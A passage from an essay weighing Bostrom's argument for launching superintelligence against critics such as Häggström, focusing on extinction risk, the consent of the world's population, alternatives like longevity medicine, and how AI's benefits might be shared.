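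He offers no survey to support that guess, and people's answers might change if they thought about growing old and dying. But telling them that they are confused about what they want would be paternalistic, and Häggström objects to paternalism that might kill everyone, though not to all paternalism.

Bostrom considers people's concern for each other. A grandmother might want to delay a launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have longer to live without it, while her grandchildren might want to hurry it so that she can benefit. He concludes that these preferences roughly cancel out. That is plausible for living members of the same family, but it doesn't cover the wish that one's children should have children of their own, or that there should still be people in five hundred years to read books and look after the places one loved. No opposing preference cancels those wishes, because nobody's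 parents would benefit from human extinction.

In the online discussion, he said he was not arguing that the person-affecting view was correct. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated truth, and that it helps to work out what each part implies before combining them. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live in the distant future. That is true, but a government can spend little on people in the distant future and still care whether any exist.

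Häggström is unimpressed by this kind of defence. He says a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if politicians might use it as a guide. That is a fair warning about how people may use the paper, since they could mistake a result about life expectancy for a result about everything that matters, but it doesn't show an error in the argument.

### The patient's permission

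Even if the odds were as good as Bostrom hopes, a surgeon would still need the patient's permission. Bostrom says the decision should depend on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much he values later years compared with earlier ones, and how much better his life would be if he recovered. The patient usually knows these things better than the surgeon, which is a good reason to require his permission.

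Launching superintelligence would put all eight billion people at risk, though they might also benefit. Its developers would share the risk, but they would also make money from the launch. Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and asks for at least the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. The benefits in Bostrom's model could give people a reason to agree, but their agreement would still be needed.

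A good surgeon would also tell the patient about other treatments. Bostrom does discuss alternatives to superintelligence, though some critics complain that he makes it look like the only way to avoid death from ageing. In one of his scenarios, people become confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. In the discussion he agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make waiting worthwhile, but said that progress had been slow. He doesn't estimate how likely a breakthrough is, although a risky operation is much harder to recommend if a safer treatment may be available in time.

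Heart surgeons also know roughly how many of their patients die. Nobody has launched a superintelligence, so the risk and the benefit are guesses. This makes Bostrom's patient more like a volunteer for an experimental operation, and doctors normally take more care over consent for an experiment than for a routine procedure.

### Who benefits from AI now

Many people already benefit from AI. In October 2025 OpenAI said that about 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, or roughly one person in ten, and other companies had users too. A free chatbot can explain a medical letter or help a student with algebra. The people of Rongelap got no comparable benefit from the hydrogen bomb.

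But these benefits don't justify the risk of extinction, because they come from current models, while the danger that worries Hubinger comes from superintelligence. A company could keep selling its current products without building anything more powerful, which is what the four nonprofits asked the court in San Francisco to order. People who value today's chatbots would keep them but lose whatever future systems might have given them, so the companies have to weigh those future benefits against the danger.

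Who uses AI now is some guide to who would get its benefits. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, most of them in poorer countries. They can't use a chatbot, though they may gain indirectly if AI helps someone develop a better drug or a hardier crop. But medicines often spread slowly, and people can die before a treatment reaches them. Effective treatment for HIV reached rich countries in the mid-1990s, and ten years later most Africans who needed it still didn't have it.

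One plan for sharing the gains is the "windfall clause", proposed by researchers at Oxford in 2020, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation received about 26% of the company when it restructured in October 2025, and said it would spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on protecting society from the risks of AI. That comes to about $3 for each person in the world. If a life is worth $1 million, as assumed earlier, $3 would compensate someone for a risk of death of about one in 300,000.

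Plans of this kind could change the answer for some people. For the farmer with 40 years left, a 10% risk of extinction becomes worth taking, in terms of life expectancy, once his chance of getting the 20 extra years reaches about 22%. To show that it was risking his life partly for his own good, a company could start by binding itself to share the benefits before it took the risk. He could hold the company to that commitment only if the launch succeeded, and he could still fairly ask who had given it permission to take the risk.
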